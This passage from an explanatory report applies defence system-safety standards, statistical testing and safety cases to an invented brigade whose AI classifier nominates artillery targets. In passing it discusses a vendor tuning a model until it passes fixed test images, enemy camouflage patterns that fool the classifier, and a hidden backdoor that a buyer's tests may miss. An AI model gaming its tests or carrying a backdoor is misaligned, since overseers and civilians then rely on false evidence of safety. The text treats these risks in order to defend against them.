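The $1 million threshold that Gregorian and Yoo used for their top category is therefore the standard's threshold for a critical mishap. The top category has no upper limit, so the death of one farmer gets the same severity rating as the deaths of more than 150 people at Minab.

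The team then chooses a probability level and reads the risk from a matrix.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B: Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C: Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D: Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E: Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

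"Improbable" generally means less than one in a million. Level F is for hazards that the design has eliminated, and a team cannot claim it based on training or warnings.

A probability means little without a period of exposure. If the brigade's reviewers work carefully, about one civilian object in 500 ends up as an approved target, which sounds unlikely. But the drones film 9,800 civilian objects a day, so the same rate produces about 20 wrong approvals daily, which is clearly frequent. A team can get a better rating by choosing a smaller unit of exposure, so anyone reviewing the rating should check the unit first.

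The risk level determines who may accept the risk. Under a policy that NDIA (2015) reproduces, the program manager could accept medium and low risks, an official at the program executive officer level could accept serious ones, and only the service or agency's head of acquisition could accept high ones. The users' representative must also agree to any serious or high risk. The Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020) absorbed and cancelled the part of the older instruction that set these approval levels, so a project should check them against the current wording.

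Local rules can change the labels too. The Department of the Air Force's (2026) supplement for the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test centre, relabels the standard's "serious" risks as "medium" and its "medium" risks as "low". A group or division commander there can accept a risk that is "serious" under the standard. Anyone who compares two projects' ratings needs to know which matrix each project used.

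### How the standard treats software

The standard uses the software's degree of control over the hardware instead of a probability of failure, which engineers can't estimate for software from past records as they can for a valve. That control category, combined with the severity of the possible mishap, gives a software criticality index from 1 to 5. The index sets the level of rigor, which is the minimum amount of analysis and testing.

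The table below covers software that could contribute to a death.

| Control category | What the software does | Index | Minimum checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no way for anyone or anything to step in reliably | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing |
| 2: Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard to act, or displays information that an operator must act on immediately | 1 | As above |
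| 3: Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with redundant independent safeguards | 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing |
| 4: Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but no operator has to act to avoid a mishap | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |
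| 5: No safety impact | Neither controls anything hazardous nor supplies safety information | 5 | None, once safety engineers have confirmed the category |

Software whose worst mishap is less severe usually gets a higher index number and requires less work. Influential software whose worst mishap is critical gets an index of 4 and needs only safety testing.

A project can also leave the work undone, but the team must then record the software's contribution to risk as high for index 1, serious for index 2, medium for index 3, or low for index 4. The program manager decides whether to pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of that risk.

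### The brigade's classifier, rated twice

If the brigade sent every nomination from the classifier straight to a gun that fired by itself, the classifier would be autonomous. Because a wrong shot could also kill someone, its index would be 1, and the vendor would have to analyse everything down to the code.

In the actual design, an analyst and the commander stand between the classifier and the gun. A project team could reasonably describe the classifier as advisory, put it in category 4 and arrive at index 3. The minimum would then no longer include analysis of design and code.

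The index does not depend on the quality of the human review. The next table is based on the invented figures from the worked example and on the assumption that the commander approves everything the reviewers pass.

| Arrangement | Category claimed | Index | Wrong approvals per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 1 | 1 | 196 |
| Reviewers reject 90% of false nominations | 4 | 3 | 20 |
| Reviewers reject half of them | 4 | 3 | 98 |
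| Reviewers reject none | 4 | 3 | 196 |

Reviewers who approve everything leave civilians in the same danger as having no reviewers, yet adding them moves the classifier from index 1 to index 3. Automation bias pushes a real team towards the lower rows of the table, especially when it has 3.7 minutes per nomination. Skipped tasks count as a high risk at index 1 but a medium risk at index 3, so under the 2015 policy the decision to accept that risk would move from the service's head of acquisition to the program manager.

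A strict reading of the standard closes part of this loophole. Category 4 covers "safety-related" information, a term the standard uses only for marginal or negligible mishaps. Information that could lead to a death is "safety-critical" and belongs in category 3 at best. Category 3 requires redundant, independent safeguards. The brigade does not qualify for it because its analyst and commander are not independent safeguards, as both rely on the image that misled the classifier. The cautious choice is category 2, which restores index 1.

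The Department of Defense also says in the standard that the table of categories is not meant to measure danger, and it requires a separate rating of the whole system's risk. Twenty wrong approvals a day would make that rating high, whatever the software's index. Reducing the work when a real safeguard exists is also reasonable, because engineers have limited time and should spend it where nobody else can catch a mistake. The fault is in giving credit for a safeguard before anyone has measured it.

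Two other provisions help a sceptical reviewer. A project must validate the effectiveness of every measure it selects to reduce risk, and that should include human review. For catastrophic or critical mishaps, projects should avoid relying only on procedures, training, signs or protective equipment, and a rule that an analyst must look at each nomination counts as a procedure.

The Department of the Air Force's supplement for Arnold goes further. It puts the probability of human error in safety-critical work at between 0.001 and 0.1, so a team that relies on human action as a main safeguard cannot rate a mishap below level C on the centre's own scale. If the brigade applied that minimum to the standard's matrix, a fatal mistake that depended on human review would always be a high risk. The brigade's careful reviewers miss one false nomination in ten, which is the top of the supplement's range,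 and its rushed reviewers miss far more.

### The edition in force and the missing guidance on AI

The edition in force is MIL-STD-882E of May 2012 with Change 1, which the department issued on 27 September 2023. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists Change 1 as current, and Arnold's supplement of May 2026 still cites it.

Change 1 concerns civilian harm. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, explains that a departmental action plan had called for safety reviews to consider features such as a way to abort a weapon after launch. The more modest changes she lists define civilian harm, add its reduction to the examples of requirements that projects must identify, and tidy some wording. They do not alter the definition of a mishap as unintentional, so a team could argue that a passer-by whose death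 the commander foresaw and lawfully accepted was not killed in a mishap. The brigade's first loss (L-1) includes that death, so its team should state in writing that the risk rating includes it too.

None of the changes concerns AI. A 2023 presentation at a conference of the NDIA, a US defence industry association, states that the standard has no guidance on AI or machine learning. The general rules still apply, because their definition of software is broad enough to include a trained model, but teams have to decide for themselves what "analysis of design" means for such a model.

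The department set up a working group in 2021 to decide whether to revise the standard, cancel it or adopt a commercial one. The group found only one plausible commercial candidate and rejected it, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that specialists had identified 62 gaps in the current edition by October 2024. If the working group recommended a revision and the department's standards council approved it, the Air Force would write a new edition, MIL-STD-882F, in stages. GlobalSpec's document history does not list that edition.

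### Proposals for machine learning

In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, Navy engineers Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) conclude that a project probably could not complete the level of rigor work for a neural network. At index 1, engineers analyse the code, for example by checking that the tests exercise each condition and show that it can change the outcome. A trained network's behaviour comes from its weights, so even a perfect result on the code would reveal little about how the network behaves. Testing every possible input is infeasible even for small systems.

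They propose giving the software less control. A project can reduce the severity of the possible mishap or, more often, add enough components that check the model for it to qualify for category 3. They regard category 3 as the safest category a project can reach for catastrophic hazards when software controls hazardous hardware or supplies safety-critical information. This view supports the strict reading of the brigade's case.

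The paper develops its proposal using an invented system in which two robots deliver hazardous packages. The robots follow satellite navigation until they are close to the recipient, then an image-recognition network guides them to the right person. Handing a package to the wrong person counts as catastrophic. The paper calls the recognition function a "seeker", the word for the part of a missile that finds its target, so the example is clearly relevant to weapons. A table of stakeholders describes a program manager who feels pressure to meet the military requirement and accepts the safety risk, and a soldier who assumes the system is safe.

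The proposal would improve many designs. For the brigade it might mean adding a radar, which is a more independent check than a second person looking at the same picture. But much of the original problem remains, because category 3 still leads to index 2 for a fatal hazard, and index 2 requires analysis of the design. Removing code analysis from the list does not make the design analysable if nobody can explain how a network reaches its answer. Nagy and Sivapragasam recognise this and propose new tasks written for machine learning.

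*Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) sets out an approach from the Army's aviation and missile safety office. The approach connects the adapted risk assessment to materiel release, the process that clears equipment for soldiers to use, and includes capturing and curating data.

Gregorian and Yoo propose an STPA-Informed Risk Matrix that keeps severity but replaces the probability estimate with the effectiveness of the measures against a hazard or loss scenario. They distinguish measures that reduce the danger through the system's design, those that detect and respond to it, and those that rely on training and procedures. These categories largely follow the standard's order of preference for safety measures.

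Applied to the brigade, the idea gives a more sensible result than the control categories do. The rule that the crew's equipment must have received confirmation within the past 30 seconds is a design measure, and the warning about an overloaded queue is detection with a response. Telling analysts to look carefully is training, so it gets the least credit. Under the software table, by contrast, the reduction comes from the analysts' presence.

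The method also gives managers a way to rank scenarios, which STPA lacks. Its weakness is that the type of safeguard is only a rough guide to how well it works. A badly designed interlock may fail more often than a well-trained crew. Two scenarios with the same kind of protection could also get the same rating even if one arises every morning and the other once in ten years. Gregorian and Yoo demonstrated the matrix on their imagined aircraft, which has no accident record to check the rankings against. The brigade could use the matrix to decide which scenarios to fix first, then test the important safeguards to measure how well they work.

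### What a clean test can prove

Every index from 1 to 4 requires safety testing, but the standard's table does not set a number of trials. Statistically, a small test can establish little about rare failures.

Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of trials, and that the trials are independent, so one result does not affect the next. The chance of passing one trial is 1 − *p*, and the chance of passing *n* trials in a row is:

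chance of no failures = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A run without failures cannot show that *p* is zero. It can make large values of *p* implausible. The usual convention is to look for the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

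*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

This is the 95 per cent upper bound, often called the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate the test can support |
|---|---|
| 30 | Below about 1 in 10 |
| 300 | Below 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | Below 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | Below 1 in 1,000,000, the standard's "improbable" |

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate may be far lower than the bound of 1 in 1,000, but the test gives no grounds for claiming so. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, or 1 in 630 for 3,000 trials. If the team fixes the fault and counts only the trials since the fix, *n* restarts at zero.

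Now suppose the ministry tests the brigade's whole system, from the drone's camera to the commander's approval, on 3,000 civilian objects, and the commander approves none of them. This would be an excellent result, since the rate in the worked example would produce about six wrong approvals. But the true rate could still be just under 1 in 1,000, which would mean almost ten wrong approvals a day if the drones film 9,800 civilian objects daily.

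To show that the system would make no more than one wrong approval in 30 days, the ministry would need evidence of a rate below 1 in 294,000. That would take a test on 882,000 civilian objects with no wrong approvals. The classifier could process the images quickly, but at its false-alarm rate of 2 per cent it would flag 17,640 for review. At five minutes each, the reviews would take 1,470 hours, or about two months for the brigade's three analysts if they did nothing else.

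Trials are also easy to overcount. Three thousand video frames of the same 30 tractors are much closer to 30 trials than to 3,000, because a model that mistakes one tractor for a launcher will probably repeat the mistake in the next frame. If each tractor counts as one trial, the bound is 1 in 10. A reviewer should therefore ask how many different objects, places and days the test covered before looking at the total number of images.

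### Why the bound does not last

The calculation assumes that the trials resemble future use. If the brigade tests in flat farmland and then moves into forest, the failure rate supported by the 3,000 clean trials may not hold there. Testing in several kinds of terrain helps, but leaves fewer trials for each. If the 3,000 trials are spread evenly over ten kinds, the 300 clean trials in each support a maximum failure rate of only 1 in 100, unless the team has good reason to think that the system performs similarly across them.

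Random tests can understate the risk when an enemy can cause a rare condition at will. If only one camouflage pattern in a million fools the classifier, the failure rate in random tests will be tiny, but an enemy who finds that pattern can paint it on every vehicle. Evidence that a system can withstand an adaptive enemy has to come from people trying to break it, and should include how much they knew and how long they tried.

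Model updates then replace the version that was tested. For a classifier, the vendor can partly solve this by running the new version on the old images. If all 3,000 results are still correct, the bound holds for the new version under the same conditions. But with each round of corrections, the vendor is tempted to adjust the model until it passes those particular images, which are then no longer a fair sample. The testers should therefore withhold some images from the vendor and replace them regularly.

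Nobody can rerun people in the same way. An update that changes which mistakes reach the analysts may change how well the analysts catch them, even if the number of mistakes falls. Suppose the brigade collects 100 useful trials of people and software together each day and receives a new model every 30 days. If it has to restart the count with each model, it will never have more than 3,000 trials, so it can never get the bound below 1 in 1,000.

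Testing is still a good way to measure common errors, and it can find particular faults. If the classifier's true rate of flagging civilian objects is 2 per cent, a test on 3,000 of them will produce about 60 false alarms, which is enough to place the rate between roughly 1.5 and 2.5 per cent. But testing cannot prove that fatal hazards are rare enough, so the project also needs designs that limit what an error can do. Run-time assurance is one such design, for cases where engineers can express the limit as a formula.

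### Turning loss scenarios into test cases

Random trials mostly repeat ordinary situations. Loss scenarios direct the testers to situations in which several conditions combine, such as a cancelled approval on a busy data link. The conversion takes four decisions:

1. The team picks out the conditions that the scenario needs, and decides how to create them.
2. It decides who takes part, using the real operators wherever their judgement affects the outcome.
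3. It writes down, before the test, the result that would count as a failure.
4. It varies one condition at a time to find where the system stops being safe.

For the brigade, the main cases might look like this.

| Loss scenario | How the testers create it | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The crew fires after a cancellation that never arrived | Fill the data link with video, then delay, drop and reorder messages | The equipment permits fire more than 30 seconds after the last confirmation |
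| A launcher waits too long in the queue | Give a real launcher a low score, then send new images of soldiers loading it | No alert appears within one minute, or no analyst opens the nomination in time to stop the launch |
| Unconfirmed strikes make the system look reliable | Show analysts a log of earlier strikes, followed by new images of grain augers | The log marks an unconfirmed strike as a success, or analysts pass more augers after seeing a favourable log |
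| An update drops a whole class of object | Run the old and new versions on images that include towed launchers | Launchers disappear from the nominations and the vendor's list of changes does not show it |
| The commander suspends a faulty classifier during an attack | Switch it off without warning in an exercise | The brigade cannot find launchers by other means |

Some of these tests check exact rules, so choosing the right trials matters more than running many of them. For the cancelled approval, the testers should try to fire 29 and 31 seconds after the last confirmation, and again when the clocks on the two machines disagree. If the equipment permits even one shot at 31 seconds, that proves it breaks the rule.

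The queue needs two measurements because the software can pass its tests while the system as a whole fails. If an alert appears on time but the analyst has learned to ignore alerts, a vendor who tests only the software would still report success.

Measuring the strike log's effect on analysts requires an experiment. The testers randomly split a large group of analysts in half and give everyone the same nominations at the normal pace. One half sees a log that reads "launcher destroyed" three times, and the other half sees the same strikes marked "unconfirmed". Suppose each half reviews 100 false nominations, and the analysts reject 70 per cent after the favourable log and 90 per cent after the accurate one. The difference of 20 points has a margin of error of about 11, so it is probably real. With only 20 nominations in each half, the margin would be about 24 points, and the testers could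 not tell whether the difference was real. These margins assume that each review is independent, so the testers need many analysts rather than two who review 100 images each.

### Testing the people and the software together

To rate the classifier fairly, the ministry needs to know how many of its mistakes the analysts catch. Neither a laboratory test of the classifier nor a separate test of the analysts can measure this, because the classifier changes what the analysts look at and how much they expect to find.

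The brigade can measure the analysts' miss rate by slipping nominations with known answers into normal shifts. If the analysts catch all of 30 false ones, the brigade can conclude only that the miss rate is below about 10 per cent, using the rule of three. To measure a miss rate near 10 per cent, the brigade might use 300 false nominations. It would expect about 30 misses and could place the rate between roughly 7 and 13 per cent. The reviews would take 25 hours in total, slightly more than a full day's work for the three analysts, so the brigade would have to spread them over several weeks or bring in extra staff.

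The planted cases must resemble the classifier's actual errors, because obvious mistakes would make the reviewers seem better at catching errors than they are. The cases should arrive during busy and quiet periods, on night shifts, and after long runs of correct nominations, when people have most reason to stop checking. The testers should also include real launchers among the planted cases. Otherwise, an analyst who rejects everything would get a perfect score while leaving the brigade exposed to rockets. Every planted nomination needs a safeguard that stops it from reaching the gun, and the team must add that safeguard to the hazard analysis.

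A comparison with analysts working alone would help show whether the classifier reduces the risk. Suppose unaided analysts would approve 30 wrong targets a day from the same imagery (another invented figure). The assisted team's 20 would then be an improvement, though still a high risk. If unaided analysts would approve only 10, the classifier would increase the risk to civilians, and the ministry would need a strong military reason to use it.

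The project should base the credit it claims for human review on this result. It should keep index 1 until a test under realistic pressure shows that the reviewers catch most of the classifier's errors and use evidence that did not mislead the classifier. If a later test shows that they have begun to approve almost everything, the project should withdraw the credit. The standard already requires projects to validate safety measures, so a program manager has grounds to do this without waiting for a new edition.

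### Who does the testing

Repeated testing on this scale needs tools. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US armed forces, called for an evaluation harness, which is software that runs a model through a set of tests, records the results and repeats the process for each version. A harness could make it routine to compare an old classifier with a new one, and let several programs share methods instead of each writing its own.

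The usefulness of a test harness depends on its cases. For the brigade, it would need images from the local terrain, cases the vendor has never seen, and a record of the exact version under test. If it scores only the model's answers, it will miss problems caused by the slow data link and the tired analyst. A buyer should ask whether it can replay a whole loss scenario with operators at their screens.

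Independent testers matter as well, because vendors and program managers both want the system to pass. The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the testing of major systems under realistic conditions and reports to Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink from about 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He argued that the office duplicated work and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year.

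The armed services still have their own organisations for operational testing, but the cut halved the staff of the office that can challenge their plans from outside the chain of command, just as AI began to need more frequent tests. A test harness can save some labour, but people are still needed to object when a program manager wants to leave out difficult terrain. It is hard to judge from outside whether the smaller office can do its job, because problems go unreported if nobody looks for them.

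Some people make a good case for moving much of the testing from before deployment to actual use. No test range reproduces every village, season and enemy trick, and a model may be out of date by the time a long approval process ends. The department's rule on deploying new models within 30 days leaves little time for such a process anyway. Delay can also kill people if an improved model would have found the launcher that the old one missed.

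The argument works best where users quickly notice errors and can undo them. The brigade often gets no feedback about its errors, so live use would cause harm without producing the knowledge meant to justify it. Even with perfect feedback, the brigade would be learning from errors that harm the people on the ground.

The brigade can get part of the benefit without that drawback by running a new version in the background, where it processes live imagery but its nominations go to nobody. This tests the model on the right terrain and against the current enemy. If the old and new versions disagreed on 150 objects in a day, working out which was right would take 12.5 hours at five minutes each. That is more than half the time of the analysts on shift, so another unit would have to do it. Background running also doesn't test how people will respond to the new version, because they never see its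 output. The brigade still needs to hold a session with planted nominations and its own analysts before the new version goes live.

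## Building and judging the assurance case

The brigade now has a hazard analysis, a risk rating and test results, and the ministry must decide whether together they justify using the system. An assurance case sets out the reasoning for that decision in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. Assurance cases that deal with safety are called safety cases, and are long established in British industries such as nuclear power and rail.

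### The parts of a case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test result, that establishes a fact. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. A case also needs context, meaning the version, place, period and users that the claim covers. For example, the claim "the classifier rarely flags tractors" may be true in the desert but false in a forest.

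A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, the evidence for it, or the argument linking the two. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. Unexpected turbulence higher up would defeat the claim. Other defeaters give reason to doubt the evidence, for example if the testers flew a different drone, or the argument, if it relies on wind at ground level, which is a poor guide to wind at altitude.

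STPA supplies much of the content.

| STPA result | Where it goes in the case |
|---|---|
| Losses | The meaning of "acceptable" in the top claim |
| Control structure | The context: who gives which commands and receives which feedback |
| Hazards and constraints | Sub-claims |
| Requirements | Lower claims, each with its own test |
| Loss scenarios | The first list of defeaters |

Teams often use loss scenarios only to write requirements, then claim that the system meets every requirement. But a requirement might not prevent the scenario it was written for. The claim also leaves out hazards that nobody identified, so the case needs a separate claim about how thorough the search for hazards was. Two independently drawn control structures would be reasonable evidence of thoroughness.

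### AMLAS: the machine-learned component

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York wrote *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, known as AMLAS. It covers a single learned component, such as the brigade's classifier, and provides a template argument for each of six stages:

1. **Scoping.** The team describes the component, its setting and the system safety requirements it must help to meet. AMLAS takes these requirements from an earlier analysis, such as STPA.
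2. **Requirements.** The team turns them into measurable demands on the model. The brigade's three analysts can give every nomination five minutes only if the false-alarm rate is no higher than 1 per cent, so the classifier must stay within that limit, including in snow and poor light.
3. **Data.** The team specifies what the data must contain, such as grain augers in every season. It then separates the data for development, the developers' own tests and final verification. The developers never see the verification data.
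4. **Learning.** The developers train the model, test it, and record their choices and the reasons for them.
5. **Verification.** People independent of the developers test the finished model against each requirement.
6. **Deployment.** The team installs the model in the real system, checks it with the actual cameras and data links, and plans how the system will detect and tolerate errors.

A problem at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. The brigade's classifier fails at the fifth stage because its false-alarm rate is 2 per cent. The ministry could demand a better model, or it could change the requirement by adding a fourth analyst. That would bring the available review time to 32 hours, almost exactly the time needed to review 386 nominations.

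Hawkins and other colleagues have also used AMLAS for a system that detects wildfires from a satellite. The brigade's problem is similar, except that an adversary can disguise what the brigade needs to detect. A bigger obstacle for a defence buyer is that the third and fourth stages depend on the vendor's data and development records.

### SACE: the whole system in its environment

A good classifier can still be part of a dangerous system. Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues (2022) address this in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments*, or SACE, which has eight stages:

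1. **Operating context.** The team defines the terrain, weather, people and other systems that its own system will encounter, and the tasks it may perform.
2. **Hazardous scenarios.** The team identifies how the system's decisions could combine with its surroundings to create a hazard. STPA can do most of this work.
3. **Safe operating concept.** The team sets the rules for safe operation. For the brigade, one rule might be that the classifier runs only over tested terrain with four analysts on shift.
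4. **Safety requirements.** The team turns those rules into requirements and divides them among the parts. The classifier's share goes to AMLAS.
5. **Design.** The team shows that the design can meet the requirements.
6. **Hazardous failures.** The team looks for dangers that the design itself introduces, such as a screen that still displays a cancelled approval.
7. **Out-of-context operation.** The team shows that the system stays safe if it leaves the conditions defined in the first stage.
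8. **Verification.** The team collects evidence that the finished system meets its requirements.

The seventh stage is especially important for the brigade, because moving into the forest takes the classifier out of its context. It is also the hardest stage, since suspending the classifier may leave the brigade exposed to rockets. SACE was written for autonomous systems, but the brigade's classifier only advises. The team would therefore have to treat the analysts and the commander as part of the system, or the case would leave out the people who decide whether to attack.

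*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) still considers the assurance of autonomous systems an unresolved problem. In one of its case studies, the requirements for a robot that grasps space debris seemed satisfactory in simulation, but experiments on a physical test rig revealed the limits of the hardware. A team that relies on simulation for the eighth stage should expect similar surprises.

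### Arguments for systems that keep changing

Traditional safety cases depend on a fairly stable design with known ways of failing. Lee and colleagues identify three features of modern AI that undermine these conditions. Developers discover some capabilities only after training or deployment, evaluators often have no agreed correct answer to measure against, and vendors can make model updates that the owner does not control. The researchers' templates therefore link claims to live measurements and make each update a reason to revisit the case. The researchers tried the approach on a government system that evaluates tenders, where mistakes waste money or are unfair to bidders but do not endanger lives.

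A comparative argument is an argument that a system is no worse than what it replaces. This is easier to test than "the system is safe", but its value depends on the baseline. If the old process killed many civilians, a new one could match it and still be unacceptable.

### A fragment of the brigade's case

Suppose the ministry adds the fourth analyst. The top claim might then be:

*Until 30 June, in its present farmland and with version 4 of the classifier, the brigade will fire on no more civilian objects than it would if its analysts searched the imagery unaided.*

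In the invented figures, unaided analysts would approve 30 wrong targets a day.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|
| SC-1: The classifier flags about 2 per cent of civilian objects | It flagged 60 of 3,000 different civilian objects in withheld images from the area | The images date from spring, and harvest will bring far more augers onto the fields |
| SC-2: Four analysts at their normal pace miss about 10 per cent of false nominations | They missed 30 of 300 planted during ordinary shifts | The planted cases may be easier than the classifier's real mistakes |
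| SC-3: The crew cannot fire without an approval confirmed in the past 30 seconds | The equipment blocked every late attempt while testers delayed and jammed the link | Standing orders may let a crew under attack fire without approval |

The first two sub-claims lead to the earlier estimate of about 20 wrong approvals a day, well below 30, and the third prevents shots that nobody has approved. But the tests can't rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 2.5 per cent and a miss rate of up to about 13 per cent. If both were that high, there would be about 32 wrong approvals a day, and the top claim would be false. Both rates are unlikely to be that high at once, but the margin is thin. Planting 1,200 cases instead of 300 would lower the worst-case figure to about 29, and would take roughly 100 hours of reviewing.

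Even if the top claim is true, there would be about 20 wrong approvals a day. The ministry still has to decide whether any military purpose justifies them, and the case needs other claims to cover launchers that the brigade fails to stop.

If the brigade moves into the forest, SC-1 fails because all its evidence comes from farmland. SC-2 also fails, because false alarms could rise so much that four analysts would have less than a minute for each nomination. SC-3 still holds because the equipment's rule doesn't depend on terrain.

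If the vendor installs version 5 while the brigade stays where it is, SC-1 loses its support until independent testers have run the new version on withheld images, which may take only hours. SC-2 also needs new evidence because the new version will make different mistakes, and collecting it could take weeks. SC-3 keeps its support unless the update also changes the crew's equipment. A sub-claim that has lost its support may still be true, but the brigade no longer has good grounds to rely on it.

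### British guidance and the Turing Institute study

British defence projects must follow JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's directive on AI. For help with the assurance case, they can use *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short guide from the ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). It recommends looking at a system in layers, from data, hardware and computing power at the bottom, through models and complete systems, to groups of systems. For the brigade, the vendor would still have to explain who labelled the augers, even after a sound test of the whole system.

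Intelligence agencies often buy AI from outside suppliers. Powell and Oswald (2024), in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, studied how to assure such systems for the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. In 2023 they reviewed the literature, interviewed 28 people from government, industry and universities, and held a workshop with 11 industry representatives.

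One comparison covered three ways to document a system. Model cards, which are short summaries of a single model, are easy to complete and compare, but often mix claims with evidence. System cards cover the model and everything around it, but it is hard to notice what is missing from the published examples. Structured arguments put more pressure on suppliers to support their claims, but they take a lot of work to write and are hard to compare.

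Powell and Oswald recommend a system card that serves as the assurance case. It has six parts: a summary, the mission and legal basis, the supply chain, performance and security, ethics, and plans for future review. The supplier and the customer ideally complete it together, and different people review it. Powell and Oswald also want an approved list of ways to produce evidence, better training for reviewers, and contract clauses that require openness.

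Standard headings make blanks easy to spot, and a busy agency is more likely to finish a card than a large argument. But a team can fill in every box without showing that the evidence supports the decision. It is better to record the facts on a card and write a short argument, like the brigade's fragment, for each of the worst hazards. Powell and Oswald had not tried their template on a real system, and they recommend doing so next. Outside help may be hard to find. techUK's *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* introduces a January 2026 briefing paper, which reports that several factors limit both supply of and demand for assurance services.

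### When the vendor or the customer must keep secrets

A vendor may refuse to hand over training data because of trade secrets or doubts about copyright. The buyer has most leverage before signing the contract. Powell and Oswald suggest clauses that:

- allow audits and spot checks, including by an independent third party
- let auditors examine the vendor's intellectual property in a protected setting
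- require a record of where each dataset came from
- oblige the vendor to report faults and to preserve a copy of the system as it was when harm occurred.

The City of Amsterdam and the European Commission have published model contract clauses that a buyer can adapt. Site visits and security-cleared contacts at the vendor also help. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* advocates common rules under which outside evaluators could examine sensitive models securely. Such rules would suit a vendor that trusts an evaluator more than a customer.

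If the vendor still refuses, the buyer can test the model on its own images. These tests measure ordinary errors but may not reveal a hidden backdoor, so the case should list the missing data as an unresolved defeater of SC-1. The buyer then has to accept that risk in writing, restrict how the model is used or choose another supplier. A warranty can compensate the buyer after a failure, but it is not evidence that the model works.

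Secrecy can also prevent an agency from telling the vendor what the system is for. The vendor can then argue only that the component performs to a stated standard under stated conditions. Cleared agency staff have to complete the argument about the real use and run the final tests. The agency can ask for results on ten kinds of terrain when only one matters, so that the request doesn't reveal where the system will operate. It can also describe an invented mission with similar demands. The danger is that neither side checks how well the invented mission matches the real one, so one cleared person should compare the two and sign the result.

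### How the Nimrod case became paperwork

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe after the aircraft refuelled in the air. Its safety case, finished the year before, had concluded that the aircraft was safe.

The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate and published his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes its findings that the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The people who wrote the safety case assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

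*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how the ministry outsourced the Nimrod safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers. Nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrods at their base helped write it, and very few people there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although nobody had properly dealt with 40 per cent of the risks, including the fatal one. The case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the bay where fuel and hot pipes lay close together.

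According to The Independent, the review found that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had deliberately not told the ministry, its customer, how large the hazard was, and that the ministry had failed in its essential job of ensuring the fleet's safety.

Leveson argues more generally, in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that agrees with them. Hazard analysis guards against this tendency better because analysts look for ways the system could be unsafe. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, objects that she gives too much weight to Nimrod and too little to the reported benefits of safety cases. But he accepts that rigorous evidence of their effectiveness is lacking, partly because it is hard to prove that a document prevented an accident. Sujan (2016) also notes studies that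 found little evidence that safety cases work as a regulatory tool.

Leveson is right about the incentive, and her criticism applies strongly to a ministry that has already paid for a system and promised it to soldiers. But Haddon-Cave himself calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. The ministry has to record its reasons, and a written argument at least gives critics something specific to challenge.

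### Keeping the case honest

Independent review is the usual remedy, but it was not enough in the Nimrod case, which had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* records. A reviewer therefore needs more than a separate employer. The brigade's reviewer needs access to the raw test results, time with the analysts on shift, and the authority to withhold approval. Most of the people Powell and Oswald interviewed did not consider outside oversight bodies essential to assurance, although one warned that internal assessors might judge their own work favourably. After Nimrod, the majority view seems too relaxed for a system that helps to choose targets.

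A team can also search for defeaters deliberately and keep a record of them. Gohar and colleagues drew on 46 papers to identify 16 things worth recording, and arranged them on a card under who, what, when, where, why and how. For the doubt about harvest time, the brigade's card might read as follows:

- **What:** SC-1 may be false at harvest, when more augers are in the fields.
- **Who and when:** An analyst raised it on 3 May, during a review of version 4.
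- **Where:** It affects the classifier's results on farmland.
- **Why it matters:** Augers resemble rocket launchers, so more of them could mean more wrong approvals.
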